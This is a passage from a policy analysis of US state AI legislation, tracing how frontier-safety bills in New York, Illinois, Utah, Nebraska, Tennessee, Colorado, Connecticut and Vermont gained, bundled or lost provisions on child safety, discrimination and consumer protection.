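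The list of contacts clearly supports the existing duties and strengthens the law, because officials need to know whom to call after an incident. The list of owners is harder to classify. It was not in any of the Senate prints before the signing, and it would work just as well without the definition of catastrophic risk. The state might want it for a safety reason, such as finding out whether a foreign government controls a developer, but the act does not state one. On the strict test it is a borderline case of accretion. It has more in common with the registration of banks and insurers, which the same department supervises, than with consumer or labor law.

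The basic report on each new model came from SB 53, where it was also a late addition. It is a small case of accretion for the same reason as in California. The fees count as strengthening because they pay for enforcing the safety rules.

None of the Senate's three prints of 2025, nor the chapter amendment, requires a developer to test for discrimination, license or disclose copyrighted training data, or compensate customers. The closest thing to consumer protection is a ban on misleading statements, which covers only catastrophic risk and how developers manage it. Keyword searches would produce some false matches:

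- **Consumers.** The amendment's findings, which borrow from SB 53's, mention that policymakers can "protect consumers", but no duty follows from this.
- **Intellectual property.** The 2025 prints refer to intellectual property only to decide who is responsible when one company sells a model to another.
- **Privacy.** The A and B prints let developers black out parts of their safety protocols to protect the privacy of employees or customers, which is an exception to a duty.

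The RAISE Act also states that its duties add to those under other laws. New York's existing rules on discrimination and consumer fraud therefore still apply to frontier developers, and the act did not have to repeat them.

### The new office and the fear of a growing regulator

Dean Ball predicted that an agency created to prevent AI catastrophes would look for other work. New York's office is the best available test of that prediction because New York, unlike California, has put one body in charge of its frontier-safety law and let it write rules. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the act expands executive power at the expense of legislative oversight. The same powers could also affect which subjects the law covers.

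The New York State Senate's text of the amendment lets the office do four things that could extend developers' duties or relax them:

1. It may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed".
2. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help "safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose of this article". The act gives three examples: information about what happened after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office.
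3. It may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.
4. It decides the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office".

The second power has attracted the most attention. Morrison Foerster reads it as permission to impose new requirements, although the act says only that the office "may consider" them. On either reading, the reference to the act's purpose limits the power. If the office demanded the results of tests for racial bias, a developer could object that the act is about catastrophic risk.

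The fourth power has the most open-ended wording in the amendment and may leave more room, because it has no such condition. A large developer cannot legally operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and an ambitious official could add questions about training data or discrimination to the form. A court would probably still read the wording in light of the rest of the act, and the daily fine for failing to file is only $1,000.

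The office cannot change the definition of catastrophic risk, approve models before release or sue a developer for breaking its own framework, since suing is the attorney general's job. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend any update to the act, so it could propose that the legislature add a new kind of harm. California's Department of Technology, by comparison, has to review only the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

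New York's funding rules discourage its office from expanding beyond safety work. Large developers pay the costs "of administering the obligations imposed by this article", so their fees should not cover work on other subjects. In Ball's story, officials go looking for problems partly because their budget is at risk, whereas New York's office has a guaranteed source of money for its safety work.

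The chapter amendment gives the office only one task, implementing the RAISE Act, but Hochul gave it a broader mission. On January 13, 2026, a week after legislators introduced the amendment, she announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which would be part of the Department of Financial Services. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that it would enforce "a suite of AI regulations". The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) describes it as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" that would keep New Yorkers safe online.

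The announcement came with other plans, including proposals to label AI-generated content and to register data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The New York State Assembly's memo on the budget bill lists both, along with a Safe by Design Act. Data brokers would register with the Department of Financial Services, which also houses DIGIT, according to the Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026). According to the Assembly's summary of the budget bill, the attorney general would issue the rules under the Safe by Design Act.

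This supports critics who expect a safety regulator to end up with other work, but it does not support Ball's explanation. The office had not had time to become idle, and no union had asked it to deal with an unwelcome use of AI. The governor wanted one office to handle several technology problems and announced this plan before the amendment creating the office had passed. In the terms used for bills, this is closer to bundling than to accretion. The plan also left the RAISE Act's text unchanged, so it gave frontier developers no duties about labels or data brokers.

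So far, the office's known work concerns frontier models. Spangler (2026) reports that Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became the office's deputy director in September 2026 and would oversee the RAISE Act's rollout (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

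Several developments would count as growth into new subjects:

- a registration form or rule that asks for information unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as the results of bias tests or a list of copyrighted training data;
- a new law that gives DIGIT power over hiring software, AI labels or data brokers;
- an annual report that recommends adding such harms to the RAISE Act;
- officials using a late or incomplete safety filing to put pressure on a developer about something else, as in Ball's example of AI tutors.

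The last would be hard to detect, because a letter about a missing document looks the same whatever the motive behind it. The second would also need careful reading, because the legislature could expand the regulator's role without expanding the frontier-safety law, for example by putting DIGIT in charge of a separate law on data brokers.

Other changes would give the office more power without changing its subject. Hochul told reporters that the state could also investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. Requiring one would place a heavy new burden on developers, but it would serve the original aim of keeping models under control. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials would read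 the reports, but developers would not have to report on anything new.

### Illinois adds the audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its definitions are much the same as California's, and like New York's amended RAISE Act, it requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. It also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Cooley points out that neither California's law nor the amended RAISE Act requires audits.

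Audit requirements had fared poorly before SB 315. SB 1047 included them but never became law, and they were removed from SB 53 in September 2025 and from the RAISE Act before its first vote. SB 315's audit requirement clearly strengthens the bill without adding a new subject, because the auditor checks a developer's compliance with rules on catastrophic risk.

The table covers the main ways SB 315 differs from a bare disclosure law. It classifies each one by comparing it with SB 53, the model for SB 315, rather than with SB 315's first draft.

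| Provision in SB 315 | Whom it protects or benefits | Would it work without the definition of catastrophic risk? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | The public, from catastrophe | Hardly | Strengthening |
| No audits until 2028 | Large developers | No | Narrowing of the audit duty |
| Internal channels for reporting | Employees, and the public through them | Depends on which reports they cover | No new subject if limited to safety |
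| Disclosure statements | State officials | Yes | Borderline, as in New York |
| Fees | The state, which recovers its costs | Yes | Strengthening |
| No private lawsuits | Developers | Yes | No new subject; limits enforcement |

The internal reporting channels follow a California precedent. Cooley notes that SB 53 requires large developers to maintain an anonymous process for employees' reports, and that the RAISE Act has no equivalent. A channel for reports about catastrophic risk fits the purpose of a frontier-safety law, but such a clause can extend beyond that purpose. The version in SB 1047 also covered reports about violations of "any other law".

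The argument that courts will stretch a safety law over time is weaker for the Illinois law and the RAISE Act because neither allows private suits. Private litigants cannot use them as they have used CEQA, the environmental law that OpenAI cited as a warning. A tenant or job applicant cannot sue, claiming that a biased decision violated either act, so judges will have fewer occasions to extend its terms. State officials could still try a broad interpretation.

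Anthropic, the safety advocacy group Secure AI and the Senate's Republican minority all sought amendments to SB 315. They are probably not the coalition that Ball and Leicht had in mind, because they had other reasons to care about the bill.

None of SB 315's main additions deals with algorithmic discrimination, copyright or general consumer protection. The evidence is weaker than in New York, because the law's main provisions don't show whether legislators added such a clause to one draft and deleted it from the next. Illinois legislators also considered a separate bill that combined catastrophic risk with duties to protect children.

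## Child-protection duties in frontier-safety bills

In early 2026, legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced bills that would have required frontier developers to guard against catastrophe and AI companies to protect children who use chatbots. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* grouped the four together at the time. The bills are the best evidence for the critics' prediction, because protecting young users of a product is close to ordinary consumer protection. But the sponsors included the child-safety duties from the start, and all four bills failed.

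### Two plans in one bill

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows most clearly how child-protection duties were combined with frontier-safety rules. Much of the bill follows California's SB 53. Its "public safety plan" corresponds to the framework that SB 53 requires from large frontier developers, and it uses nearly the same computing and revenue thresholds.

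The next section requires a second document, a "child protection plan", from any large frontier developer that operates a "covered chatbot". A covered chatbot is a service that gives humanlike answers, is likely to attract minors and has at least a million monthly users.

Under the bill, a child safety incident occurs when a chatbot treats a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. For example, a developer must report an incident if its chatbot sends a depressed teenager messages that would be considered reckless coming from an adult. Harm to one child is enough, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

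Most of the procedure is the same for both plans. The developer describes its risk assessments and its use of outside evaluators, publishes summaries before it releases a new model, and reports incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation of either plan and $3 million for each later one.

The duties on catastrophic risk are stricter in some ways. Only they require regular reports to the state on models that a company uses internally, and only they set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that discovered its chatbot encouraging a child to attempt suicide would still have 15 days to report it. However, the child-safety duties cover more models, because they apply to a frontier developer's chatbot even if it runs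 on a model too small to be a frontier model.

### Four bills from one template

The other three bills impose child-safety duties on more companies than Utah's does. They cover any covered-chatbot provider that, together with its affiliates, has at least $25 million in annual revenue. A startup that built a popular companion app on another company's model might have had duties under Nebraska's bill but would have had none under Utah's.

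| Bill | Plans | Who has child-safety duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Two separate plans | Large frontier developers that operate a covered chatbot | Stalled after a White House memo; failed |
| Nebraska LB1083 | One joint plan | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue | Committee replaced the whole text; failed |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Two separate plans | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue | House passed its version; Senate did not |
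| Illinois SB3261 | One joint plan | Chatbot providers with $25 million in revenue | Went to a subcommittee; failed |

Penalties also differ. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), a chatbot provider would have faced up to $50,000 per violation and a large frontier developer up to $1 million. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026), a summary of the Tennessee bill, gives the same $50,000 limit for chatbot providers.

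The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) was broader than Utah's bill in two other ways. It created a fund for young people's mental health services that would not depend on any definition of catastrophic risk. It also let the attorney general change by rule which companies counted as frontier developers or large chatbot providers. California's legislators had removed a similar power from SB 53.

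The bills share a template. Utah, Nebraska and Illinois all define their plans as a "documented technical and organizational protocol", and the Tennessee and Illinois bills have the same title. Those two seem to share a drafting mistake. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* requires every large chatbot provider to assess child safety risks, but defines these as risks from a chatbot that a frontier developer operates. Read literally, the bill would require a provider that had never trained a frontier model to write a plan about a risk it could not pose. LegiList's summary of the Tennessee bill contains the same mismatch. The definition makes sense in Utah's bill, where only frontier developers have duties, so the drafters probably started from a text like Utah's and forgot to update the definition. Nebraska's definition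 avoids the problem.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, is a plausible source of the template, but the accounts cited here do not name an author. Andrew Doris of the group, which later sought amendments to Illinois's SB 315, testified for the Nebraska bill. He also explained the Tennessee bill to a state advisory council, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). The Utah sponsor's announcement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credits "AI experts and child safety groups".

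### Child protection from the first draft

Under the clause test, the combination is bundling. The Utah, Nebraska and Illinois bills contained both child-protection and catastrophic-risk duties when introduced, and Tennessee's already had "Child Protection" in its title. No committee or later supporter added child safety to a bill that had covered only catastrophic risk.

Critics can fairly reply that the four bills adapt SB 53, which has no child-protection plan. If SB 53 counts as the first draft of all these bills, its text gained a second subject, child protection, as it spread to other states. Comparing the drafts of a single bill cannot detect that addition.

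The sponsors presented child safety as a main purpose of their bills, not as a concession. Representative Doug Fiefia, the Utah sponsor, was also preparing a bill on minors' use of chatbots. He told Deseret News (2026) that both bills "come from the same place", namely that AI was already shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up. Cabrera's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026) reports that he presented HB 286 by telling the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide with guidance from ChatGPT. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager and Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary introduced their bill to protect "children and families", according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*.

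Supporters of the Nebraska bill at its February hearing included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the state attorney general's office. This partly fits the coalition argument, since groups with other main concerns backed a safety bill that contained rules they wanted. But they were not the allies Dean Ball and Anton Leicht had in mind. Ball feared that AI safety would become a generic left-wing cause, whereas this coalition included religious and family groups and formed around a Republican senator's bill. The critics also expected coalitions to bring in other subjects, but none of the four bills required developers to test for discrimination, license copyrighted training data or protect jobs from automation.

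### How the bills failed

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further reasons. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting any changes that would satisfy them.

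The House then set the bill aside, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). A later summary, PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026), wrongly says the bill died in the Senate. By March 6, a Utah child-safety advocate was calling the bill dead and blaming the memo, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

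Nebraska's bill changed more than any other in this group. The banking committee voted 7 to 0 to advance it, but with an amendment that struck out the whole text and substituted another senator's chatbot bill. The substitute, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026), contained no duties on catastrophic risk. It would have:

- kept chatbots with "human-like features" away from minors and required age checks;
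- restricted how companies use the data of adults as well as children;
- let users sue for $100 to $10,000 per incident.

The substitute covered platforms of any size that operated or distributed a generative AI system. It would therefore have applied to far more companies than the original bill, although it dealt only with chatbots and similar products. The legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

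The new privacy rules and private lawsuits count as accretion, and they are much more substantial than the late additions to SB 1047 or SB 53. But they replaced the safety duties, so a frontier developer would have had no duties on catastrophic risk. This is the closest any of these bills came to Leicht's prediction that more popular causes would push catastrophic risk out of AI legislation.

Something similar happened in Tennessee, where the cause is clearer. On April 7, Yager told a Senate committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), he said the bill now covered "only chatbots" and no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers. Axios also reports that White House officials pressed for changes in Nebraska, but does not say they asked for the committee's substitute.

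On April 15, the Tennessee Senate sent its version back to committee, where it died. The House passed HB 1898 by 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). That vote is weak evidence of support for the original combination. The House adopted three amendments that day, which LegiScan lists but does not describe, and the Senate sponsor had already given up the duties on catastrophic risk.

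Illinois's SB3261 went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media in February and gained several co-sponsors (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). It was the strictest of the four bills on catastrophic risk because it barred large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, much as New York's original RAISE Act had. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, listed all four as failed by late June.

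### Did the combination help?

Child safety probably helped the bills at first. It gave Republican sponsors a familiar reason to regulate AI companies and brought in groups that might not have testified about cyberattacks or runaway models. Fifty Republican state lawmakers later wrote to President Trump to protest federal pressure on such bills. Their letter, which Axios quotes, mentions both "risks at leading AI labs" and "young people". The advocacy group ARI also defended HB 286 largely as a way to protect children.

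Legal and political considerations also favored including children. The administration opposed most state regulation of AI, but StateScoop reports that Trump's December 2025 executive order and a later policy framework made exceptions for some child-protection rules. Doris argued that the Tennessee bill fell within these exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies built their models.

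Including child-protection duties did not protect the rest of the bills. The White House opposed Utah's bill despite its child protection plan. In Tennessee, it accepted a bill about children's use of chatbots but wanted the rest removed. That compromise was easy because the bill's two parts were separable, so Yager could drop the duties on catastrophic risk and still have something to offer parents.

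The combination gave industry groups another objection. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Nebraska's LB1083 "incorrectly combines" two kinds of rules that need "fundamentally different regulatory approaches". It preferred LB1185, which covered only chatbots. Nebraska's governor approved a law that included a chatbot act on April 14, three days before LB1083 died. Parents' groups had less reason to fight for the joint bill once they could get protection from a separate law.

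Illinois offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. On February 3, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB3261 and SB3312, the second of which covered frontier safety without child protection. Neither became law. Her later frontier-safety bill, SB 315, became law without child-safety duties, so those duties were not necessary to pass a frontier bill in Illinois. This doesn't show that they hurt a bill's chances, because SB3312 failed without them. Legislators in a Democratic state also had less reason to worry about offending the White House.

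Separating child protection from frontier safety would not necessarily have saved either one in Utah, where a stand-alone chatbot bill, HB 438, also failed, according to Public Citizen's tracker. Federal opposition explains the results in Utah and Tennessee better than the combination of subjects does. NetChoice, another trade association, opposed the Tennessee bill partly because it would conflict with the federal policy of deregulation (NetChoice 2026).

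### One subject or two?

There is a good case for treating child protection as a consumer provision that these safety bills carried. It protects individual users of a product, and in three of the states it covered companies that might never train a frontier model. Nebraska's first draft opens as an act "relating to consumer protection". The child-safety duties would also work just as well if the definition of catastrophic risk were deleted, which is almost exactly what Yager's amendment did.

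Supporters could answer that both sets of duties deal with severe harm from AI models and use the same method, in which companies write a plan, follow it and report failures. Utah's bill fits this description best, since it put both duties on the same developers, with the same regulator and penalties. Frontier-safety law also covered some harm to individuals, since SB 53's incident reports include a loss of control that injures a single person.

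The first reading is more convincing. Legislators could use the same method for almost anything. If they required a "discrimination plan" with outside evaluators and a 15-day reporting deadline, critics would rightly call that a new subject. But the similarity may help explain why these bills took on child safety and not copyright. A developer can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in much the same way as it tests whether a model will help someone build a weapon, while licensing books for training data is a different kind of task.

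### Bills that a count of laws would miss

None of the three frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois contains a child-protection plan. But four of the eight frontier-model bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name in their review of the 2026 sessions combined catastrophic risk with child safety.

Counting bills has the opposite weakness, because a single legislator can introduce a bill and most bills fail whatever they contain. The failure of the four bills is evidence that legislatures resist this kind of widening only if legislators rejected them for covering two subjects. In Utah, a committee unanimously approved the combination before the White House intervened. In Tennessee, Yager's amendment removed the duties on catastrophe and kept those on child safety, while the Nebraska committee replaced both with a different bill about chatbots.

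## Laws that were broad from the start: Colorado, Connecticut, Congress and the European Union

Some AI laws and bills regulate catastrophic risk, bias and copyright together. They support the critics' prediction only if they began as catastrophic-risk bills and picked up the other subjects later. A bill that started broad and later added rules on frontier models can end up with similar text, but it doesn't support the prediction.

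Legislators cut Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination heavily, so its history can also show whether frontier-safety bills shrink because of their subject or because AI bills in general shrink.

### Colorado's first draft

Colorado's SB 24-205 grew out of a group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states who began meeting in the summer of 2023. According to Byte Back (2024), a law blog, Connecticut State Senator James Maroney led the group and then coordinated his drafting with Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate. Rodriguez filed the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. It largely followed Maroney's bill, Connecticut's SB 2.

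The introduced text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), told developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the bill's specific requirements gained a legal advantage, because a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise. For deployers, the main requirements were:

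- a risk management program, setting out the people and procedures the company uses to find and reduce discrimination;
- an impact assessment of each system, at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial change;
- a notice to consumers when a system plays a substantial part in a consequential decision about them;
- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated against someone.

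For example, a bank that used scoring software to decide on loans would have had to analyze every year whether the software unlawfully disadvantaged some groups, and write down what it had done about it.

The first draft also had a section on general-purpose AI models, which later accounts of the law seldom mention. From 2026, the developer of such a model would have had to document how it trained and tested the model, and give deployers enough information to understand the model's limits. The developer would also have had to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a detailed summary of its training content. Other sections required developers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that software could detect them, and deployers to tell consumers that such content was artificial.

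Much of the model section follows the European Union's AI Act, whose text negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. In nearly identical words, both require the developer to describe what the model "is designed to optimize for and the relevance of the different parameters". The European act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Colorado bill left those duties out. The bill also had no threshold for computing power. It defined a general-purpose model as any AI system that showed "significant generality", could competently perform a wide range of tasks and could form part of other products, so the section would have covered many models well below the frontier.

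Colorado's first draft covered bias, copyright and consumer disclosure but had no rule on catastrophe. Those three topics are most of what critics expect a safety bill to pick up. Rodriguez included them from the start, so all of them count as bundling.

### What four weeks in the legislature changed

Byte Back reports that legislators removed the model section to narrow the bill and to answer concerns raised in consultations and at a Senate committee hearing. They also removed the duties on marking AI-generated content. In the Senate's amended text, Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), the section after the deployers' duties deals only with telling consumers that they are interacting with an AI system. The summary at the front of a Colorado bill describes the version its sponsor introduced and does not reflect later amendments, so checking this history requires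 reading the clauses themselves.

Legislators narrowed the rest of the bill too. They removed criminal justice remedies and "essential goods and services" from the list of consequential decisions. They postponed the main duties from July 2025 to February 2026 and gave the attorney general sole power to enforce them, whereas the first draft had included district attorneys. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were exempted from risk programs and impact assessments if they met certain conditions. Insurers and banks could count as compliant if they followed comparable rules from their own regulators.

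One group of changes instead strengthened the bill without changing its subject. The first draft gave consumers a notice but no way to challenge a decision. The Senate's text gave a person who lost a job or loan the right to learn the main reasons, correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

The House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8, the last day of the session, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists no duties on copyright or general-purpose models.

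It also lists none on catastrophic risk. Neither the introduced bill nor the 2026 replacement requires developers to prevent mass casualties, large-scale damage or loss of control over a model. The replacement's "safety clause" is a standard Colorado provision declaring a law necessary for public peace, health or safety. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, refers to the original law's "safety and testing requirements", it means tests for discrimination.

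The broad bill lost subjects as it moved through the legislature. This is weak evidence about whether bills pick up provisions, though, because outside groups had only four weeks to ask for additions.

### Two years of delay and a lawsuit

Business groups objected at once. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Polis asking for a veto, arguing that legislators had rushed the bill through without studying which gaps in existing law it needed to fill. Polis signed it anyway, but he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed a letter promising to revise it, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

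The revision took two years. Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) blamed "certain groups" for seeking a liability system that, it said, no other state had and that would have raised legal risks for all businesses. Consumer and labor representatives had taken part in the talks. Legislators agreed only to delay the law's start to June 30, 2026.

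That autumn, a working group of lawmakers, state officials and others took over. The group settled on a proposal after six months and 11 drafts, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose chief executive was a member. The group published the proposal on March 17, 2026, although Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that even the group's members thought the text needed more work.

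On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law. It made four constitutional claims, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out:

1. The law compelled speech and discriminated between viewpoints, in violation of the First Amendment.
2. It regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
3. Key provisions were too vague.
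4. It violated the Equal Protection Clause.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later and focused on the fourth claim. It argued that the law forced companies to prevent unintended differences in results between races or sexes, yet exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption had been in the bill since the first draft and covered systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

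Weiser then said he would not enforce the original law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, appeared on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

The working group published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued, and the Colorado Chamber reports that SB 26-189 includes all of the group's recommendations. This suggests that the lawsuit did not kill the law. The federal lawsuit may have hurried legislators or made them more willing to settle, but the pressure to cut the law was much older, and the governor had supported it since the day he signed the law.

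### What the replacement keeps and drops

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps notices to consumers but drops the duty to look for discrimination. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

| Subject | SB 24-205 as passed in 2024 | SB 26-189 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
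| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies | Narrowing |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | None | Narrowing |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Narrowing |
| Telling consumers that they are dealing with an AI system | Required unless obvious | None | Narrowing |
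| Notice before a decision | Statement about the system and its purpose | Short notice, which can be a public posting or link | Narrowing |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, with the type and source of the data | Description of the system's role within 30 days; more on request | Mainly narrowing |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Narrowing |
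| People protected | Colorado residents | Also nonresidents whom Colorado businesses evaluate for opportunities in the state | Strengthening |
| Chance to correct a violation | A defense for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognized risk framework | 60 days after a notice from the state, if a cure is possible | Mainly narrowing |

Under the original law, an employer that used a program to rank job applicants would have had to assess it for discrimination at least once a year. The replacement drops that requirement, but the employer must post a notice and explain the program's role to applicants it rejects. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong date of birth or ask a person to look at the application again, but one applicant's file does not show whether the program ranks a whole group lower.

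Ordinary discrimination law still covers the employer, and the replacement makes that law somewhat easier to apply. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for unlawful discrimination from an automated decision, divides fault between them and voids contract terms that shift liability from one to the other. This helps most when someone already suspects discrimination and can afford to sue. The replacement creates no new right to sue, and it budgets $46,190 for the state's law department in the first year, enough for less than half of a full-time position.

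The act also has wide exemptions. Most of it does not apply to health-care providers and insurers covered by federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. According to Byte Back, the new definition also excludes legal services and systems that use only publicly available or de-identified data (data that no longer identifies anyone).

### Two judgments on the cuts

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center regretted the loss of the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objected that many of the organizations most likely to use automated decisions were exempt, and that people whose rights a company violated could not sue under the act. The last objection also applies to the original law, which only the attorney general could enforce.

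Business critics had found the original duties too uncertain and expensive. According to CFO Dive, xAI called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. The objection has some force, because a company could follow every listed procedure and still not know how large a difference between groups a court would tolerate. But the law covered only differential treatment or impact that was already unlawful, so it did not let the attorney general invent new kinds of discrimination. The Colorado Chamber's chief executive, Loren Furman, praised the replacement as a "balancing act" that other states would probably copy, and Polis called it a model for the rest of the country.

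EPIC is right that the replacement no longer requires anyone to prevent the harm the original law was written to address, though it may be cheaper and clearer. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, conceded to KUNC that the remaining consumer protections were "not as much as I would have liked".

Some business groups are dissatisfied with the smaller law too. In October 2026, technology, banking and other groups asked Weiser to rethink his proposed rules, partly because they had so little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Weiser had scheduled a hearing for October 26, about two months before the act takes effect.

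In July 2026, the Trump administration published a proposal against ideological bias in AI that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported this two months after the original law's repeal.

### Narrowing in both families

Companies complained about the cost and uncertainty of Colorado's law, and legislators removed some of its strictest duties, as happened with SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In Colorado, as with the RAISE Act, the governor also wanted a weaker law than the one the legislature had passed.

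Most of the cuts to California's bills came before the final vote, whereas Colorado's largest cuts came two years after the governor signed its law. The law's duties had not yet taken effect, so both sides had to argue from predictions of how well they would work and what they would cost.

Bills about catastrophe are not the only ones that get narrowed, so the narrowness of SB 53 should not be credited entirely to sponsors who kept other causes out. The same pressure from industry and governors that removed audits from SB 53 could also have discouraged legislators from adding a bias rule, since even a separate bias rule had trouble surviving in a state whose Senate majority leader had written it.

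Colorado's experience also casts some doubt on Anton Leicht's expectation that popular causes will crowd out provisions on catastrophe. Its law was entirely about discrimination, but that focus did not protect the law. A popular cause may reach the agenda without leading to strict duties in the final text.

### Connecticut and Vermont

Maroney's SB 2 passed Connecticut's Senate in April 2024, but a veto threat from Governor Ned Lamont kept it from a vote in the House. Two years later, Connecticut enacted SB 5, also known as the CART Act, with a different combination of provisions. It includes reporting channels for frontier developers, rules on automated decisions and AI companions, and a "sandbox" in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Mills reports that some of its duties began on October 1, 2026, including one that requires employers to say in official notices of mass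 layoffs whether AI played a part.

Connecticut's SB 5 came out of a broad effort to regulate AI that later extended to frontier safety, not out of a narrow bill about catastrophe. The state's legislators had been working on automated decisions since at least early 2024, before Senator Wiener's SB 1047 had reached the floor in California. Critics could point to SB 5 as the kind of law they fear, since it regulates frontier developers, labor and consumer products at once, but the frontier clauses are only one part of a much broader law.

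The layoff rule also shows why being in the same statute is weak evidence that two provisions share a purpose. The rule applies to employers whether or not they have trained a model, and it would work the same way if the legislature deleted every mention of frontier developers. An employee of a frontier developer can likewise use a reporting channel without any rule on layoffs, and putting both provisions in one law does not give either group of companies the other's duties.

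Vermont's H.341 bundles the subjects more tightly. Its central category, "inherently dangerous" AI systems, includes systems that make consequential decisions, powerful general-purpose models that could have military or criminal uses, and generative AI. A landlord's screening software and a model that might help someone build a weapon can therefore fall under the same label. The sponsors chose a definition of danger broad enough to cover both, rather than starting with catastrophe and then adding housing and jobs.

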